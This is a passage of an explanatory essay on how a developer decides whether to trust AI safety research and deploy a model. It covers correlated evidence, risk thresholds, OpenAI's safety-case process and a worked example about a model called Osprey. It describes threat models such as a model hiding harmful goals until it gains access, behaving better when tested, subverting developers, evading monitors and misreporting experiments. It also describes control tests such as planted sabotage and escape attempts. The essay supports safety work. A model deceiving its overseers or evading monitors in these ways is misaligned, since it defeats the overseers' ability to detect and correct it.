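More studies can't fix this. Let q be the chance that the shared assumption holds and n the number of favourable studies. Together they multiply the odds of safety by

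0.9ⁿ / [q × 0.3ⁿ + (1 − q) × 0.9ⁿ].

Dividing the top and bottom by 0.9ⁿ gives

1 / [q/3ⁿ + (1 − q)].

As n grows, q/3ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the result approaches 1/(1 − q) but never exceeds it. If q is 90 per cent, the cap is 10.

| Favourable studies | Chance the model is unsafe, if the studies are independent | Chance the model is unsafe, if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 29% |
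| 2 | 10% | 17% |
| 4 | 1.2% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | Practically zero | 9.1% |

After the fourth study, the developer should spend its money on checking the assumption. If the check raises q to 99 per cent, the cap rises to 100, and the same ten studies leave about a 1 per cent chance that the model is unsafe. The developer could get a similar result by basing five of the ten studies on a different theory, if that theory also has a 90 per cent chance of being true and doesn't fail for the same reasons.

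The cap is exact only if the studies provide no evidence when the assumption is false. If they could still distinguish slightly between safe and unsafe models, a very large number of them could eventually exceed it. But the cap can also be lower than it looks, because q should be the chance that the assumption holds *if the model is unsafe*. For example, the assumption may be that the model doesn't recognise tests and behave better during them. That may be quite likely for models in general but much less likely for an unsafe one.

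Bowkis and colleagues warn that shared assumptions can be hard to find. Two papers that use the same technique are easy to spot, but a group of papers can be dependent even when any two of them are independent. The connections can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, for example, every paper that ruled this out fails at the same time.

An AI agent could choose a few key papers so that people have fewer connections to work out, but they would then have to trust the agent's choice. Bowkis and colleagues also point to Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that show which conclusions depend on which assumptions and how a change in one probability affects the others. These networks can do the arithmetic, but they can't include an assumption that nobody has noticed.

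*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim, Garg and colleagues, compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a four-option question, two models choosing at random among the wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. These models are now old, and answering test questions is much easier than judging research, so the 60 per cent figure is only a warning that models judging research may share mistakes.

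Suppose two AI reviewers each get 20 per cent of four-option questions wrong. If their errors are independent and they choose wrong answers at random, an answer they agree on is wrong about 2 per cent of the time. If instead they are both wrong on the same 10 per cent of questions, and give the same wrong answer to 60 per cent of those, that figure rises to about 8 per cent. Using a second reviewer from another company may help, but the developer should test both on the same questions before counting their agreement as two opinions.

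### How sure is sure enough

How confident someone needs to be depends on what they plan to do. Let p be the chance that a conclusion is wrong, B the benefit of relying on it if it is right, and L the loss if it is wrong. Both should be measured against the best alternative, which is often to wait. On average, relying on the conclusion is better than the alternative if (1 − p) × B is greater than p × L. Rearranging this gives

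p / (1 − p) < B / L.

In words, the odds of error have to be lower than the benefit divided by the loss.

Suppose a developer would gain 1 million dollars by using a safe model and lose 50 million by using an unsafe one. Using the model is worthwhile only if the odds that it is unsafe are below 1 to 50, which means the probability p that it is unsafe must be below about 2 per cent. Ten favourable studies would easily bring p below that threshold if they were independent, but would leave it at 9 per cent if they shared an assumption.

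A conclusion can be reliable enough for some uses and not for others. A mathematician who builds on one of OpenAI's unformalised manuscripts might save a month if it is right and waste four months if it is wrong. Building on it is worthwhile if the chance that it is wrong is below 20 per cent. A bank using the same theorem to protect its customers' money would have to be far more certain.

The rule is based only on the average outcome. An organisation should leave a wide margin if the loss would be permanent or would destroy the organisation, since it could not make up the loss later. The loss also has to include harm to other people. If a faulty AI agent shuts down a cloud service, hospitals may lose much more than the developer does, and a developer that counts only its own losses will set the threshold too high.

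If the possible loss is enormous, the threshold falls almost to zero, and anyone could block a project by inventing a terrible enough outcome. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that this problem doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities of disaster that people claim are far from tiny. That seems fair for AI as a whole, but it doesn't settle what to do about a particular model whose estimated risk is one in ten million. It is more useful to ask for evidence of both the large loss and the low risk, and to remember that rejecting the project may also have serious downsides.

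### Relying on it in stages

A developer can often make the decision in stages. If it first uses a model where failure would do little damage, L is smaller and it can accept a higher chance of error. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in isolated computer systems, use by the company's own staff, and release to the public. The company requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. It relies mostly on confinement and monitoring at first, then more on the model's good behaviour as the model gains access to more systems. In August, OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it studied smaller ones.

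Success at an early stage may be weak evidence about the next one. A model with a hidden harmful goal could behave well for months while waiting for more access. Some problems may also appear only in larger training runs. So the developer should include tests that a model can't pass just by waiting. For example, staff can secretly add sabotage to some of the model's work and see whether the monitors catch it. To test confinement directly, OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out.

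The assumptions also need watching after the decision. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that safety engineers work on a system from the start of development until it is retired, and that they state the conditions under which they consider it safe. Each assumption that the decision depends on should therefore have a named person who checks it and a clear sign that would show it had failed.

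The developer should decide beforehand what will make it stop, because people who depend on a system can easily find reasons to ignore a warning. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a rule that OpenAI adopted in the summer. When monitors report that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the report was a false alarm.

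Pausing by default makes sense because a mistaken pause usually costs little. If an unnecessary pause costs 100,000 dollars and ignoring a real attack costs 50 million, staff should pause whenever the chance of a real attack is more than about 0.2 per cent, even though nearly all the pauses would be false alarms. But the rule may be too slow. OpenAI aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of the first sign of trouble, so almost an hour could pass before anyone stops the model, and Knight Capital lost 460 million dollars in 45 minutes. The monitoring also adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the activity it covers.

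Some decisions can't be undone. Once a company publishes a model's parameters, for example, other people can keep copies. The company therefore has to weigh the full possible loss before publishing, whatever plans it has for monitoring.

Waiting has drawbacks too, and it helps only if the developer might learn something that would change its decision. Suppose a three-week test would delay a project that earns 1 million dollars a week. The project has a 5 per cent chance of containing a flaw that would cost 200 million, and the test would catch half of such flaws. On average the test saves 5 million dollars and the delay costs 3 million, so the test is worth doing. If the developer would go ahead whatever the test showed, it would only lose the 3 million. A general pause can also delay the research that would make it safe to continue, which may be why OpenAI gave safety and alignment work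 priority when it moved its paused projects to more secure systems.

### OpenAI's call for safety cases

On 28 September 2026, after a summer of incidents with its AI agents, OpenAI proposed a formal version of this kind of decision in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper calls for structured safety documents before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a leading model learns from rewards for what it does. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star" because it doesn't yet expect to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

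Most of the people judging the safety case would work at OpenAI. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that someone from another team would write a dissent, looking for gaps in the case and estimating the risk independently. The training team would have to respond. The case would then go to senior leaders, including the research lead or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom could veto the run. The senior leader in charge of the run would be accountable for the case. If someone found a new problem that might invalidate the case, OpenAI would follow a prepared plan to pause all affected training.

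Letting any one of the three veto the run makes sense when a wrong approval would do much more harm than a wrong refusal. If each has a 70 per cent chance of noticing a fatal flaw and they judge independently, all three will miss it less than 3 per cent of the time. But they read the same documents and work for the same company, so they could easily miss the same things. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would also give vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff, so that the power isn't all at one level of management.

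thezvi also worries that a safety case built from a list of known risks will leave some out, and doubts that all of OpenAI's guidelines together would amount to an adequate case for a sufficiently advanced system. The author of the dissent could help with the first problem by estimating P(not A), the chance that the case as a whole is wrong for a reason nobody has listed. The people who wrote the case are badly placed to make that estimate.

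The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the September guidelines covered only this kind of training, not the use of finished models. By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and now required a review before each new stage. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them. An older OpenAI post, *update on safety and security practices*, named Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as the committee's chair.

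Outsiders have a more limited role. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

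Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims they will assess:

1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests do not get models to do so.
3. Models have not tried to do so while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

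The evidence for the second and third of these four claims depends partly on the fourth. If the fourth is false, a model might have tried to subvert a test, or its work for staff, without anyone noticing. That evidence would then be much weaker, so Apollo should probably check the fourth claim first.

Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI can remove confidential information from them but can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers the same access as employees, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the programme appears much more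 restrictive.

The British government's AI Security Institute leaves this decision to developers. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) offers help in developing standards but says the institute does not seek to impose requirements on developers.

### Whether safety cases can set the pace

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues against letting safety cases determine how fast companies develop AI. The proposal he criticises would stop a company whenever outside auditors found its argument for deploying a model unconvincing. He compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, the brakes may work more slowly than expected. Someone could also steal a dangerous model, or the methods for making one, before the company had deployed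 anything.

The cliff comparison applies less to OpenAI's September guidelines, because they require an argument before training continues, not just before release. But a company could have an excellent argument that its model will behave well and still have the model stolen by someone who retrains it for an attack.

Westover's more serious objection is that nobody knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while companies pressed them to approve, and dangerous work could continue with official approval. Different auditors might also treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety. He adds that companies might wait too long, which would delay the benefits of AI and could let an adversary get ahead.

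He would prefer simple limits for now, such as a ban on using any model for AI research until six months after it was made. An auditor can check a date far more easily than a theory of how models form goals. But somebody still has to choose six months rather than two or twenty, and nobody has better evidence for that choice than for a safety case. Simple limits also treat a well-tested model and an untested one alike.

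A company could use simple limits to set the earliest date for a decision and a safety case to decide whether to go ahead. To reduce the pressure on the judges, it could publish the acceptable risk and the size of the possible loss before anyone writes the case. Whether that would work depends on how much the judges' estimates shift when a lot of money depends on their approval, which no one has yet measured.

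### What the developer decides about Osprey

By now the developer of Osprey has finished the checks that took days or weeks. The training logs confirm that the tests took place halfway through training. A separate team planted harmful goals in 30 copies of Osprey, and the tests found all 30. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 10 per cent for the share of planted goals that the tests miss. Goals that arise on their own may be harder to find, so the developer estimates an 80 per cent chance that the tests would have found such a goal if there was one.

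Nobody has checked whether Osprey's goals had stopped changing by then, and the developer puts the chance that they had at 60 per cent. If the two conditions are independent, there is about a 48 per cent chance that both hold, so Heron's argument has roughly an even chance of failing. The developer estimates that if it fails, Osprey has a 2 per cent chance of deliberately doing serious harm during six months of unrestricted use. The overall risk is then about 1 per cent.

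Unrestricted use would save 10 million dollars, while serious harm would cost the developer and others about 2 billion. Unrestricted use is therefore worthwhile only if the risk of serious harm is below about 0.5 per cent, which it isn't. These estimates are rough, and the developer would accept anything from 0.2 to 3.5 per cent as reasonable. The developer declines Heron's offer to run a hundred more experiments on small models, because they would all depend on the assumption that Osprey behaves like a small model.

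The developer turns to its second argument, which relies on restricting Osprey and having staff approve each of its changes. Restricted use would save only 6 million dollars, so the risk has to be below 0.3 per cent. In a trial, staff catch 46 of 50 acts of sabotage that their colleagues planted. Osprey might hide sabotage better than the colleagues did, so the developer assumes that the restrictions would stop only 80 per cent of serious attempts. On that assumption, the restrictions reduce the risk to about 0.2 per cent, which is low enough.

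One reviewer then finds that the two arguments overlap, because the staff look for sabotage with the same program that tested Osprey halfway through training. If the program has a blind spot, the restrictions might stop only half the attempts, and the risk would be 0.5 per cent. The developer replaces the program with one that another team built to look for different signs, then repeats the trial.

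The risk could still be as high as 0.7 per cent if the most pessimistic estimates are right. So for the first month, Osprey works only on copies of less important software, with backups that it can't reach. The month's work is worth half a million dollars and the worst plausible loss is 20 million, so even a 2 per cent risk of that loss would be acceptable. A month without problems will be fairly good evidence about accidents, which Heron's argument didn't cover, but weak evidence about deliberate harm, because a model could delay deliberate harm until after the first month but wouldn't delay honest mistakes.

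The developer appoints a manager who has no stake in Osprey's success to decide whether to continue after the month. Osprey can move to restricted use on the main systems if accidents have been rare and staff are still catching at least 80 per cent of newly planted sabotage. It goes back to the copies if staff fall below that rate or somebody changes Osprey's tools, and it stops work if the logs show that Heron misreported an experiment. Outside researchers are looking for small models whose goals change late in training. If they find one, the manager will treat Heron's argument as failed. That would raise the estimated risk from about 0.2 to 0.4 per cent and make even restricted use on the main systems unacceptable.

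Heron's theory has therefore only halved the estimated risk, from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The restrictions cut it by a further factor of five, and the developer's staff can test them every week.
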